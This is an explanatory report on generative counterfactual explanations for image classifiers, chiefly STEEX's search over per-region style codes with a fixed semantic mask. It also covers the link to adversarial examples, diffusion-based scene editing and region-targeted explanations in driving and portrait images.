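# Generative counterfactual explanations for image classifiers that preserve scene structure

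## What is a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns a label to a picture. A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a slightly altered version of the picture that the classifier labels differently, where a person can interpret the alteration. The difference between the two pictures indicates something the decision depended on. Researchers build such pairs to examine models, usually neural networks, whose millions of internal numbers cannot be read as reasons for a decision. One family of methods makes the altered picture with an image generator, which is a network trained to turn a compact code into a realistic image. These methods change the appearance of regions in the scene while keeping its layout fixed.

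Suppose a classifier takes the view from a car's windscreen and outputs either "move forward" or "stop". At one junction it outputs "stop". This is usually explained with a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. The map might highlight the traffic light, but it would not show whether the red colour mattered or just the presence of a light. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to motivate counterfactual explanations. Here, the explanation is an image of the same street with a green light, which the classifier labels "move forward". *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about pedestrians. A heat map can mark a person at the kerb, but it cannot show whether it matters that the person is facing the car.

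Saliency maps have other weaknesses. Zemni and colleagues cite evidence that some hardly depend on the model and act as edge detectors. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* that a disease can affect most of a medical image, in which case the map highlights nearly everything. A counterfactual image also gives some information about location. Singla and colleagues subtracted one altered image from another and got a heat map roughly as good as those from standard saliency methods.

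The definition comes from outside computer vision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. More generally, a counterfactual explanation is a statement that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible, which Wachter and colleagues describe as finding the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

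Such a statement concerns the inputs, so the applicant can use it without knowing how the system works internally. Wachter and colleagues point out that it can show that a decision depends on an attribute but can't rule out that dependence. If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, then the treatment of that applicant depends on race. The treatment may still depend on race when the nearest counterfactual keeps it the same, because other counterfactuals may change it.

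### The objective

Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Write $M$ for the classifier, $x_q$ for the query image (the original whose classification needs explaining) and $y$ for the target class (the label that the altered image should receive). In the form that Jacob and colleagues use, the task is to find

$$\arg\min_{x}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(x),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(x_q,\,x)$$

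The search runs over candidate images $x$ while the classifier stays frozen. The decision loss is high when the classifier gives the target class a low probability, and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one; a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability. The distance term grows as the candidate moves away from the query image. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. At zero, nothing ties the result to the original. At a very high value the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone, and the label never flips. (Wachter and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the decision term instead, so a large $\lambda$ in their paper pushes the other way.)

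The choice of distance strongly affects the result, as an example without images shows. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 or 1. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With plain squared distance, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Dividing each variable by its typical spread brought the grade averages back into a normal range. The first answers were valid solutions to the problem as posed, but they did not describe any possible student, and no term in the objective ruled that out.

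### Why a search over pixels goes wrong

The same problem occurs on a far larger scale with images. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels consists of 393,216 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and the distance is the sum of squared changes. Shifting every number by 1/255, a single brightness level that nobody would notice, gives a distance of about 6. Repainting a traffic light ten pixels square from red to green, with two colour channels changing by 0.8 each, gives a distance of 128. If the classifier's score responds slightly to each tiny shift, and the search moves every number in the direction that favours the new label, the effects add up over nearly 400,000 numbers. If the total is enough to flip the label, minimising the distance will produce the invisible change instead of the green light.

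An adversarial example is an image altered to change a classifier's decision without changing anything meaningful to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term after finding that imperceptible changes to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarizes that work as also showing that the same altered image often fools classifiers with different architectures or training data. The standard illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda next to a copy that looks identical but gets the wrong label.

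The method that produces counterfactual explanations can also produce adversarial attacks. Wachter and colleagues noted this, calling the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) formulates both as one constrained problem, and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent. An explanation therefore needs some further property to distinguish it from an attack.

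Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial images do not serve as counterfactual explanations. Attack methods use the wrong distance measure, which spreads small changes over many variables, and the images they produce lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They cite attacks that change a single pixel, where the change is sparse and visible but still explains nothing. They also note that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they are hardly impossible images. Browne and Swift argue instead that an explanation must use variables that mean something to people, as income does to a loan applicant, whereas the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing to anyone.

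Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses different criteria to distinguish the two. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may well be classified correctly, as when redrawing one stroke turns a handwritten 6 into a 5. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be somewhat farther away. These criteria are useful for sorting cases, but they do not help much with the practical problem, since the nearest image across the decision boundary may still differ from the query only by invisible speckle. Browne and Swift's diagnosis suggests searching over variables that carry meaning instead.

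Freiesleben's survey of the causes of adversarial examples includes the view of Ilyas and colleagues that these examples exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people do not use. If this is right, a pixel-level counterfactual could accurately show what the classifier responds to and still be useless to a viewer.

### Searching a generator's codes instead

The usual remedy replaces pixels with the codes of a generator $G$, which turns a code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. With $z_q$ for the code of the query image, the objective becomes

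$$\arg\min_{z}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z)),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(z_q,\,z)$$

The procedure starts from the code $z_q$, generates an image from it, runs the classifier on the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the code. It then adjusts the code slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The weights of the generator and classifier stay fixed, but both networks must be differentiable to compute the gradient.

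Two properties of the generator are meant to keep adversarial noise out of the counterfactual. The generator has learned to produce images like those in its training set, so it should be unable to produce imperceptible speckle. Its code also has far fewer entries than an image has pixels, and each entry ideally controls something a person could name. Both properties depend on the particular generator, and the formula does not guarantee them. The formula also requires the query image to have a code. In practice $G(z_q)$, called the reconstruction, only approximates the query image, and any error in it appears in the counterfactual alongside the intended edit. Zemni and colleagues therefore require that the classifier give the reconstruction the same label as the query image.

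Three types of generator recur in this work:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks. An encoder compresses an image into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Codes are easy to obtain, but the images tend to be blurry.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The images are sharper, but a basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of an existing photograph takes extra work.
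- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from noise and cleaning it up over many steps. Zemni and colleagues credit explanation methods built on diffusion with better-looking results than DiVE, an earlier VAE method, and with less control over the variety of explanations.

Some generators also take a semantic mask, which assigns every pixel a category such as road, car or skin. The mask sets the layout of the image, while the codes control the appearance of each region.

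A counterfactual explanation does not require a generator. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) takes a real image of the target class and copies pieces of it into the query image until the label changes. The pieces are cells in a 7-by-7 grid of the classifier's internal features rather than patches of pixels. The method adds a term that favours swaps between similar parts, because earlier versions could replace a bird's wing with another bird's head. This suits telling similar species apart, where every image has a beak and a wing to compare. But two street scenes rarely match part for part, and the method does not produce a natural-looking altered photograph.

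### Test images and scores

Most of the experiments use images of faces or streets. CelebAMask-HQ contains 30,000 high-quality portraits, each with a semantic mask of 19 categories and labels for 40 attributes. The classifiers under study usually detect smiles or predict whether a person looks young. The older, coarser CelebA dataset has about 200,000 celebrity faces, which researchers typically shrink to 128 by 128 pixels. BDD100k contains 100,000 varied driving scenes. Its extension, BDD-OIA, adds 20,000 scenes with four yes-or-no labels for whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left, or turn right. The labels describe what the situation permits, so "move forward" and "stop" can both be true of one scene.

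Three scores appear throughout this report. The flip rate, or success rate, is the share of altered images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the feature statistics of the altered images with those of real images, and a lower value means the two sets are more alike. LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two images, here an altered image and its query.

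### Two early methods and where they failed

Progressive Exaggeration (Singla et al.) builds the objective into GAN training instead of running a new search for every image. The user requests a shift in the classifier's output, say from 20% "smiling" to 70%, and the generator receives this request and the query image's code. During training, the discriminator must classify the result as real, and the classifier's output on it must match the request. A request for no shift, or a shift followed by its reverse, must return the original face. Requesting progressively higher outputs then produces faces that smile more and more, and Singla and colleagues compare this control to a "tuning knob".

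On CelebA smiles, it reached an FID of 35.8, against 106.3 for xGEM, an earlier VAE-based method. On chest X-rays, the average heart size grew as expected with the requested probability of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but the images lost fine detail, including the shape of the collar bones. *DISSECT* (2021) notes that the method finds only one route across the decision boundary, so when a classifier relies on several cues, the user sees only one mixture of them.

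In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) addressed that limit with a method called DiVE. They trained a VAE whose code entries should each control a separate property, froze it, and searched for several changes to the query's code at once. Their objective combines the decision and distance terms with a diversity term that penalises changes pointing in the same direction. They also wanted to avoid what they call trivial explanations, such as adding a smile to flip a smile classifier, which is correct but tells an engineer very little. Flipping the same classifier by changing hair colour exposes a fault. So some variants of DiVE estimate which code entries influence the classifier most and prevent the search from changing them.

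"Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations" uses a second network to count non-trivial explanations. An altered face counts if it changes the classifier's answer but not the second network's. For a classifier of youth, 5% of Progressive Exaggeration's images passed, compared with 44% of DiVE's and 51% of those from DiVE's best variant. This test treats an explanation as good when the classifier gets the altered image wrong, so a good explanation also meets Freiesleben's condition of misclassification for an adversarial example. However, a viewer can see what changed, which supports Browne and Swift's way of distinguishing counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples.

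Progressive Exaggeration and DiVE could both reveal a bias planted in a classifier, but they understated it. Rodríguez and colleagues, repeating an experiment by Singla's group, trained a smile classifier on data in which the men smiled and the women did not. When the target was "smiling", Progressive Exaggeration changed the apparent gender of the face in 12% of cases and DiVE in 22%, while the classifier's measured bias was 75%. When the target was "not smiling", the two methods changed it in 35% and 36% of cases, while the measured bias was 67%.

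These experiments all used small pictures of a single centred subject. Jacob and colleagues used the published code to train both methods on larger portraits and on driving scenes. The table gives the FID for the smile classifiers and for the "move forward" classifier.

| Method | CelebA, 128×128 | CelebAMask-HQ, 256×256 | BDD100k, 512×256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 52.4 | 141.6 |
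| DiVE | 29.4 | 107.0 | no usable images |

The figures outside the first column come from a team with a rival method, and FID values computed against different sets of photographs are only loosely comparable. DiVE's failure is clear even without a precise comparison. Its reconstructions of the driving scenes were almost uniformly grey, and on the larger portraits a face-recognition network matched only 45.9% of its unedited reconstructions to the right person. Progressive Exaggeration did produce street scenes, but it edits overall style, which Jacob and colleagues judge unsuited to images with many small, independent objects. This is a serious defect for a driving classifier, because the colour of a light a few pixels wide can determine the decision.

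A street scene can plausibly be edited in many more ways than a face, so sharper images alone would not have made its counterfactuals easy to interpret. The classifier's output might flip because a light changes colour, road markings fade, the weather clears, a pedestrian appears or an obstacle replaces a car, and one counterfactual can combine several of these changes. Jacob and colleagues argue that even with a complete list of possible edits, the user would still have to work out which ones are relevant. They therefore restrict the edits in advance by fixing the scene's layout and varying only its appearance.

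## How can an image's appearance be changed while its layout stays fixed?

STEEX separates a query image into a semantic mask, which holds the layout, and a set of style codes, which hold the colours and textures. It then searches over the style codes while keeping the mask fixed. Jacob and colleagues use three pretrained networks, which stay frozen during the search.

A segmentation network, $E_{\text{seg}}$, assigns every pixel of the query image to a category. For street scenes, this is a DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation architecture, trained on 10,000 BDD100k images with annotated masks covering 20 categories. An encoder, $E_z$, computes one style code per category from the image and its mask. The generator $G$ generates an image from a mask and a set of codes. Given the query's own mask and codes, it produces the reconstruction. If the code for "traffic light" changes, $G$ redraws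 the same street with traffic lights of the same size in the same places, but perhaps green instead of red.

### A separate style for each region

In principle, STEEX works with any generator that takes a mask and a separate style code for each category. Jacob and colleagues chose the generator from *SEAN* (Zhu, Abdal and colleagues, 2019), a GAN designed for photo editing. Its best predecessor, SPADE, also generated images from a mask but used a single style code for the whole image, so a search over that code could hardly turn a traffic light green without also changing the sky and the road.

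SEAN's encoder first converts the image into 512 feature maps, each recording how strongly some visual pattern is present at each location. It then averages each map over all the pixels of a category, so the road, for example, is described by 512 numbers, and an image with $s$ categories by a 512 by $s$ table. Zhu and colleagues use averages because they want the style to be independent of the region's shape. The average records how much of a pattern the road contains but loses most of the information about where the pattern was.

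The generator has to put the outlines back, and it gets them from the mask. It copies each category's code into every pixel of that category's region, producing a "style map" in which all road pixels carry the road code and all car pixels carry the car code. This map then controls the generator's internal layers. Let $h_{c,y,x}$ be the value in channel $c$ of some layer at position $(y,x)$, with $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ the mean and standard deviation of that channel. SEAN replaces the value with

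$$\gamma_{c,y,x}\,\frac{h_{c,y,x}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\;+\;\beta_{c,y,x}$$

Ordinary normalisation layers use one scale $\gamma$ and one bias $\beta$ per channel. Here both differ from pixel to pixel, and each is a mixture of two parts:

$$\gamma_{c,y,x}=\alpha_\gamma\,\gamma^{s}_{c,y,x}+(1-\alpha_\gamma)\,\gamma^{o}_{c,y,x}$$

A small convolutional network computes $\gamma^{s}$ from the style map, and another computes $\gamma^{o}$ from the mask alone. A learned weight $\alpha_\gamma$ mixes the two, and the bias has the same form. The mixing weights in a trained network typically lie between 0.35 and 0.7, so both parts matter. Zhu and colleagues expected the mask part to supply rough structure and the style part to add detail, but they found the interaction too complicated to describe that way.

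During a STEEX search, the car code enters the network only at pixels that the mask marks as car, and the mask part of the formula never changes. Colour and texture can therefore vary while the outlines should stay in place. However, convolutions mix neighbouring pixels, so an edit can spread slightly across a boundary.

The generator also has to learn to follow the mask. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running a segmentation network on generated images and comparing its output with the input masks. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network labelled 93.6% of pixels correctly, against 93.7% on real photographs. They also measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over categories. It fell from 66.2 on real photographs to 57.9 on generated ones. Since mIoU counts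 a rare category as heavily as a common one like road, the gap suggests that the generator draws small or unusual objects badly, which matters for a driving classifier that depends on traffic lights. On portraits, mIoU was slightly higher for generated faces (75.7) than for real ones (73.1).

Zhu and colleagues train the encoder and generator together to reproduce photographs, while a discriminator penalises unrealistic output. Because of this joint training, STEEX can get the code for an existing picture in a single pass through the encoder, a step that is usually difficult with GANs. The reconstructions are fairly good for 2019. In a survey of 600 questions, participants chose SEAN's version of a face as the closest to the original 68% of the time, compared with 23% for Pix2PixHD, another GAN, and 9% for SPADE.

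"Style" here includes more than colour. The code passes through a separate transformation at each layer. When Zhu and colleagues mixed codes from two faces at different depths, early layers controlled larger features and late layers mainly controlled the colour scheme. They suggest that early layers might determine whether hair is wavy or straight. A style code can therefore change structure inside a region, such as whether a car's rear lights are lit, if the generator has learned where such structure belongs.

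STEEX uses one code per category, so all the cars in a scene share a code. SEAN can also compute one code per object if the dataset labels objects individually, but STEEX does not use this option. Codes for categories absent from the mask have no pixels to act on, so changing them cannot add a traffic light to a scene whose mask contains none.

### The search

With the mask $S_q$ of the query image held fixed, and $z_c$ denoting the code for category $c$, the objective from the previous section becomes

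$$\arg\min_{z}\; L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(S_q,z)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{N}\lVert z_{q,c}-z_c\rVert_2^2$$

STEEX uses the negative logarithm as its decision loss. The distance is the sum of the squared differences between the query's codes and the new ones across all $N$ categories. With 20 categories and 512 numbers per category, the search has 10,240 variables, compared with 393,216 for the pixels of a driving scene.

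Jacob and colleagues give the procedure for a classifier with two classes:

1. Run the classifier on the query image and take the opposite class as the target $y$.
2. Compute the mask $S_q=E_{\text{seg}}(x_q)$.
3. Compute the codes $z_q=E_z(x_q,S_q)$ and set $z=z_q$.
4. Generate the image $G(S_q,z)$, run the classifier on it and compute the objective.
5. Update $z$ by one gradient step, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01.
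6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until 100 updates are complete, then generate the final image from the last $z$.

They set $\lambda$ to 0.3, the highest value that kept the flip rate above 99.5% on the training data. The same value worked for all five classifiers they studied, and the flip rate stayed above 99.5% on the evaluation images. The near-perfect flip rate is therefore partly a result of how they tuned the method.

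Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the classifier initially gives the target class a probability of 0.02. The decision loss is then 3.9, and at a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.7. Reaching the decision boundary therefore lowers the loss by 3.2, enough to offset the penalty on a squared distance of up to 10.7. Continuing from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the loss by only another 0.64, which offsets the penalty on a squared distance of about 2. A larger $\lambda$ makes the distance penalty outweigh this smaller reduction, so the image stays near the boundary. When Jacob and colleagues lowered $\lambda$, a face that the classifier had scored at 0.01 for "young" reached 0.61, 0.91, 0.96 and 1.00.

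The objective also determines which codes move. At a minimum, the gradients of the two terms cancel, which gives

$$z-z_q=-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\nabla_z L_{\text{decision}}$$

Each entry has moved in proportion to its influence on the classifier's loss at that point, although 100 steps may stop short of an exact minimum. This proportionality is desirable in an explanation. However, squared distance penalises a single large change more than many small ones, and nothing in the formula pushes small changes to zero. When STEEX noticeably changes only a few regions, either the classifier responds mainly to those regions or the generator renders the other changes too faintly to see.

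Jacob and colleagues also note that codes for different categories can have different scales in the generator, so the raw sizes of changes to, say, sky and car may not be comparable. Their distance adds these changes without rescaling them, as plain squared distance did in Wachter and colleagues' law-school example. In STEEX, editing a category therefore adds little to the distance if a small numerical change to its code makes it look quite different.

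### What changed in streets and faces

When Jacob and colleagues searched for edits that would change the driving classifier's decision from "stop" to "move forward", the search mostly changed lights. A red traffic light faded until it looked switched off, or a green one appeared in its place, and the brake lights of the car in front faded. With the target reversed, green traffic lights faded and brake lights came on. A human driver would also use these cues, and a viewer can name them without help.

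In some of the edits towards "stop", the texture of the road also changed slightly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a spurious correlation, a pattern that happened to accompany "stop" in the training data without being a reason to stop. But a squared distance would also be expected to produce a faint change over a large region, and we can't tell from these pictures which explanation is right.

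They also suggest that the classifier may have learned to attend mostly to the vehicle in front, because in one scene the brake lights of the car ahead faded more than those of a car in the next lane. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both cars take their appearance from the same code. The search could not dim one car separately, and could at most find a change to the shared code that the generator rendered more strongly on the nearer car. The classifier's gradient may have favoured such a change, but the difference could also come from the way the generator renders the code.

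On portraits, the edits for the smile classifier appeared in the lips and in the skin around the mouth and eyes. The lips are a separate category, so their outline was fixed, and the search could add or remove a smile only by changing shading and texture. For the youth classifier, the search added or removed wrinkles and changed the texture of the hair. All these searches could change any category's code, but the user can also limit the search to chosen categories, such as traffic lights, so that all other codes keep their original values.

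### What the method needs

STEEX needs the classifier's gradients, so it only suits users who have the model's weights. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) presents an alternative that needs only the classifier's outputs. On the driving classifier, this method reached a flip rate of 81.8% but altered most of each image. The paper concludes that general-purpose methods are poorly suited to complex scenes.

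The generator must also have been trained on the same kind of image as those being explained; a SEAN trained on faces cannot generate a street scene. Jacob and colleagues reused the weights that SEAN's creators had released for large portraits, but they had to train new models for the driving scenes and the smaller portraits. For a new application, such as medical scans, a user would have to collect images with masks, train a segmentation network on them and then train the encoder and generator before explaining any decisions.

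Finally, the method needs a usable mask for every query image. Query images rarely come with annotated masks, so a segmentation network generates them. This network can be trained on a different dataset. For example, CelebA has no annotated masks, so Jacob and colleagues enlarged its images, ran them through the network they had trained on CelebAMask-HQ, and shrank the resulting masks to the original image size.

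Jacob and colleagues tested how much errors in inferred masks matter by replacing them with the annotated masks from CelebAMask-HQ. They measured identity preservation, the share of altered faces that a face-recognition network still matches to the person in the query image.

| Classifier | Masks | Identity preserved | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smile | inferred | 97.6% | 21.9 |
| Smile | annotated | 98.9% | 21.2 |
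| Young | inferred | 96.0% | 26.8 |
| Young | annotated | 98.2% | 25.7 |

Perfect masks help only slightly, so segmentation is not the main obstacle for portraits. But portraits are an easy case, since every face has the same parts in roughly the same places. The test did not cover driving scenes, where the object that determines the classifier's decision may be a few pixels wide. If the segmentation network mislabels a distant traffic light as building, the light shares the buildings' code, and the search can change its colour only by changing the appearance of every building in the scene.

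### From GANs to diffusion models

Much of the work on generating scenes from masks has since moved from GANs to diffusion models. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) claims to be the first attempt to use diffusion models for this task. One argument for the switch, given in *IIDM* (2024), is that a GAN must satisfy both the mask and the desired style in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model can approach them gradually as it removes noise. Many recent systems start from Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained text-to-image model, and add the mask as a further input. They commonly do this with ControlNet, an add-on that learns to make the pretrained model follow an edge map, a depth map or a semantic mask.

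In an early application to driving, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) trained a ControlNet on Cityscapes and redrew the dataset's scenes from their masks, using text prompts for night, rain, snow, fog or India. They tested 40 segmentation networks on the synthetic images and compared the scores with those on real photographs of the same conditions. The correlation between synthetic and real scores was 0.85 for night, 0.86 for rain and 0.85 for snow.

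A GAN did almost as well in the same comparison, with 0.83 for night, 0.84 for rain and 0.81 for snow. However, it needed real photographs of each condition for training, while the diffusion model needed only a phrase in the prompt. At least for this purpose, the main advantage of diffusion was that users can request conditions that nobody has photographed.

Diffusion models do not always follow the mask. *D3S2* (2026), which generates training images from masks with a version of Stable Diffusion, reports that small objects such as barrels and benches sometimes vanish, probably because large structures dominate the early stages of denoising. It preserves more of these objects by starting from a noisy code computed from a real photograph instead of from random noise. A method for explaining driving decisions would need a similar remedy, because those decisions can depend heavily on a small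 light.

### Edits that keep the mask and test the model

The most detailed recent work on changing appearance under a fixed mask also concerns segmentation networks. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Gen4Seg, a pipeline that edits the colour or material of an object, or the weather or artistic style of a whole image. These edits leave every outline in place, so the original annotations remain valid. Gen4Seg can also move and shrink objects, in which case the mask changes with them.

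In Gen4Seg, a vision-language model first describes the photograph, and a language model then changes one attribute in the description, such as the colour of a horse. The pipeline converts the photograph into the noise from which the diffusion model would regenerate it. It then removes that noise twice, once using the old description and once using the new one. It copies internal features from the first run into the second to preserve the structure of the scene, while a ControlNet keeps the output aligned with the annotated mask. When only one object should change, the pipeline also restores the original content outside that object at every step.

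Copying features from the photograph is important for preserving layout. Yin and colleagues compared their street scenes with those of Loiseau's group and found that Loiseau's method had altered the layout of the street. They attribute this to conditioning the generator only on a mask and a text prompt. A semantic mask can give a whole row of houses the single label "building", so a generator can redraw the houses inside that region even when the mask stays fixed.

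None of these edits is optimised against the models under test. Gen4Seg uses a gradient step, but only to concentrate the edited word's influence inside the object's outline, and this step doesn't use the tested model's output. The only segmentation network in the pipeline is a stand-in that filters out faulty pixels. It compares the error at each pixel of the edited image with the average error for that category on real images, and discards the pixel's label if the error is more than twice or less than half that average. A counterfactual search looks for edits that sharply change a model's output, but this filter may discard some of those edits as artefacts.

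Yin and colleagues ran 13 segmentation networks on the edited images. The table gives the average mIoU for the two benchmarks they built, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA. "Unedited" images passed through the diffusion model with their descriptions unchanged, so comparing against them separates the effect of the edit from that of regeneration.

| Edit | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 83.2 | 43.9 |
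| Colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Material | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style | 76.2 | 35.6 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that all the networks are more vulnerable to changes of material than to any other change of appearance. The Pascal-EA figures strongly support this, but on COCO-EA, changes of weather and style reduced performance more on average. The safer conclusion is that material matters more than colour when a single object changes. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the diffusion model links attributes that should vary separately. They report, for example, that turning an object to wood may also turn it brown.

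Such a test measures how much performance drops over many images when an attribute chosen by a person is changed. STEEX instead produces a counterfactual explanation for one image, starting from a target label and finding the attributes itself. The test can produce a rate, which a single counterfactual cannot, but it will miss any weakness that nobody thought to test. If a driving classifier responded to road texture, for example, an engineer would learn this from the test only by deciding to edit roads.

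Optimising a diffusion model's output against another network while the mask stays fixed is certainly possible. Kniesel, Hermosilla and Ropinski (2025), in *Active Learning Inspired ControlNet Guidance for Augmenting Semantic Segmentation Datasets*, do it to produce harder training images. At each denoising step $t$, they estimate the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy code $x_t$, run a segmentation network on the estimate and adjust the code:

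$$\hat{x}_t = x_t-\eta_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}_0)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ steers the image towards content that is difficult for the segmentation network, and $\eta_t$ sets the strength of this guidance. Of the three measures of difficulty tested, the network's uncertainty in its labels worked best. Networks trained on the guided images outperformed those trained on unguided ones.

If $\mathcal{L}$ were instead a classifier's decision loss, plus a term to keep the result close to a query image, this would be much the same search as STEEX with a diffusion model in place of the GAN. But it would again have to deal with adversarial noise, because a diffusion model does not by itself rule out imperceptible attacks. Kniesel and colleagues cite several works that use guided diffusion to create them.

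No explanation method of exactly this kind seems to have appeared yet. Recent diffusion methods for counterfactuals choose where to edit in other ways. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the regions most relevant to the decision, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) derives its mask from the classifier's gradients. The gradient-based mask marks which pixels may change but not what they depict, so it does not by itself keep an object's outline in place inside the editable area.

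## What does it show when only a chosen region may change?

In one of STEEX's counterfactuals for a driving scene, the traffic light has turned green and the brake lights of the car ahead have gone off. The classifier now outputs "move forward" instead of "stop", but a viewer can't tell whether both changes were needed. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the user choose which categories the search may edit, and they call the result a region-targeted counterfactual explanation. If the user chooses only "traffic light", the method looks for a change to the traffic lights that flips the decision, while the cars, the road and everything else keep their original style codes.

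The ambiguity is likely to arise in many scenes, because squared distance favours several moderate changes over one large one. An unrestricted search will therefore tend to dim the brake lights whenever the classifier responds to them at all, even if a green light alone would have flipped the decision. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a similar difficulty, which is that counting how often a feature changes in counterfactuals does not show whether it is necessary for the flip, part of a set that is sufficient for it, or spurious. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* adds that scattered edits leave room for confirmation bias. For example, a viewer who expects a driving classifier to depend on traffic lights may notice the green light and not look for other changes.

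### Freezing the other codes

Let $T$ be the set of categories that the user has chosen. The objective has the same form as before, but only the codes in $T$ can vary:

$$\arg\min_{(z_c)_{c\in T}}\; L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(S_q,z)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{c\in T}\lVert z_{q,c}-z_c\rVert_2^2,\qquad z_c=z_{q,c}\ \text{for } c\notin T$$

The rest of the procedure stays the same. In the code that Jacob and colleagues released, the user types a list of category names, such as "road, car, motorcycle" for a street or "skin, nose, glasses" for a portrait. Choosing one category out of 20 cuts the search from 10,240 variables to 512, without retraining any of the networks.

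### Lights, buildings and wrinkles

When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change in the scene described above, the classifier's decision still flipped to "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way. The flip therefore did not require switching off the brake lights. They point out that such a result can reveal a safety-critical fault, since a vehicle acting on this output would drive into the car.

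The mask limits what this result shows. It keeps the car in the same place in every counterfactual, so dimmer brake lights are about the only sign of movement the method can add. Neither image tests how the classifier would respond to an empty lane.

Jacob and colleagues also targeted cars, roads and buildings. They report that changes to traffic lights and brake lights "often" flipped the decision, but they give examples rather than a flip rate for each region. Surprisingly, green gleams on building facades produced "move forward", and red gleams produced "stop". The colours have the same effect as on a traffic light, which suggests that the classifier may respond to coloured light wherever it appears. An unrestricted search could easily miss this, because it can usually reach the target class with smaller changes to the real lights. Targeting a region that should be irrelevant is therefore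 a useful way to look for faults.

Jacob and colleagues targeted two groups of categories in portraits for the youth classifier. Editing the skin, neck and nose mostly added wrinkles, while editing the hair and eyebrows turned them slightly grey. The table gives the classifier's "Young" score for three faces.

| Face | Query image | Skin, neck and nose edited | Hair and eyebrows edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
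| First | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Second | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

All six edits took the score below 0.5, so either group could flip the decision on each of these faces. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely mostly on skin texture and wrinkles, because editing the skin lowered the score further. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the skin group has three codes to the hair group's two and usually covers more of the face. Differences in scale between the categories' codes may also have affected the result.

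### A worked example

An invented example with just two variables shows how the final score depends on the settings of the search. Let $L$ be the code of the traffic light and $C$ the code of the car ahead. Both are 0 in the query image. Raising $L$ makes the light greener, and raising $C$ makes the brake lights dimmer. The classifier's probability of "forward" is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2L+C-2)}}$$

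At the start $p$ is 0.12, so the classifier outputs "stop". The search minimises

$$-\ln p+\lambda\,(L^2+C^2)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.3 and both codes free, the minimum is at $L=1.09$ and $C=0.54$, where $p$ is 0.67. The classifier outputs "forward", and the picture shows a greener light and dimmer brake lights. With the car's code frozen, the light must change slightly more, to $L=1.25$, and $p$ is 0.62. The change to the brake lights was therefore unnecessary, as in the real scene. The joint search included it because two moderate changes incurred a smaller penalty than one larger change and raised the probability further.

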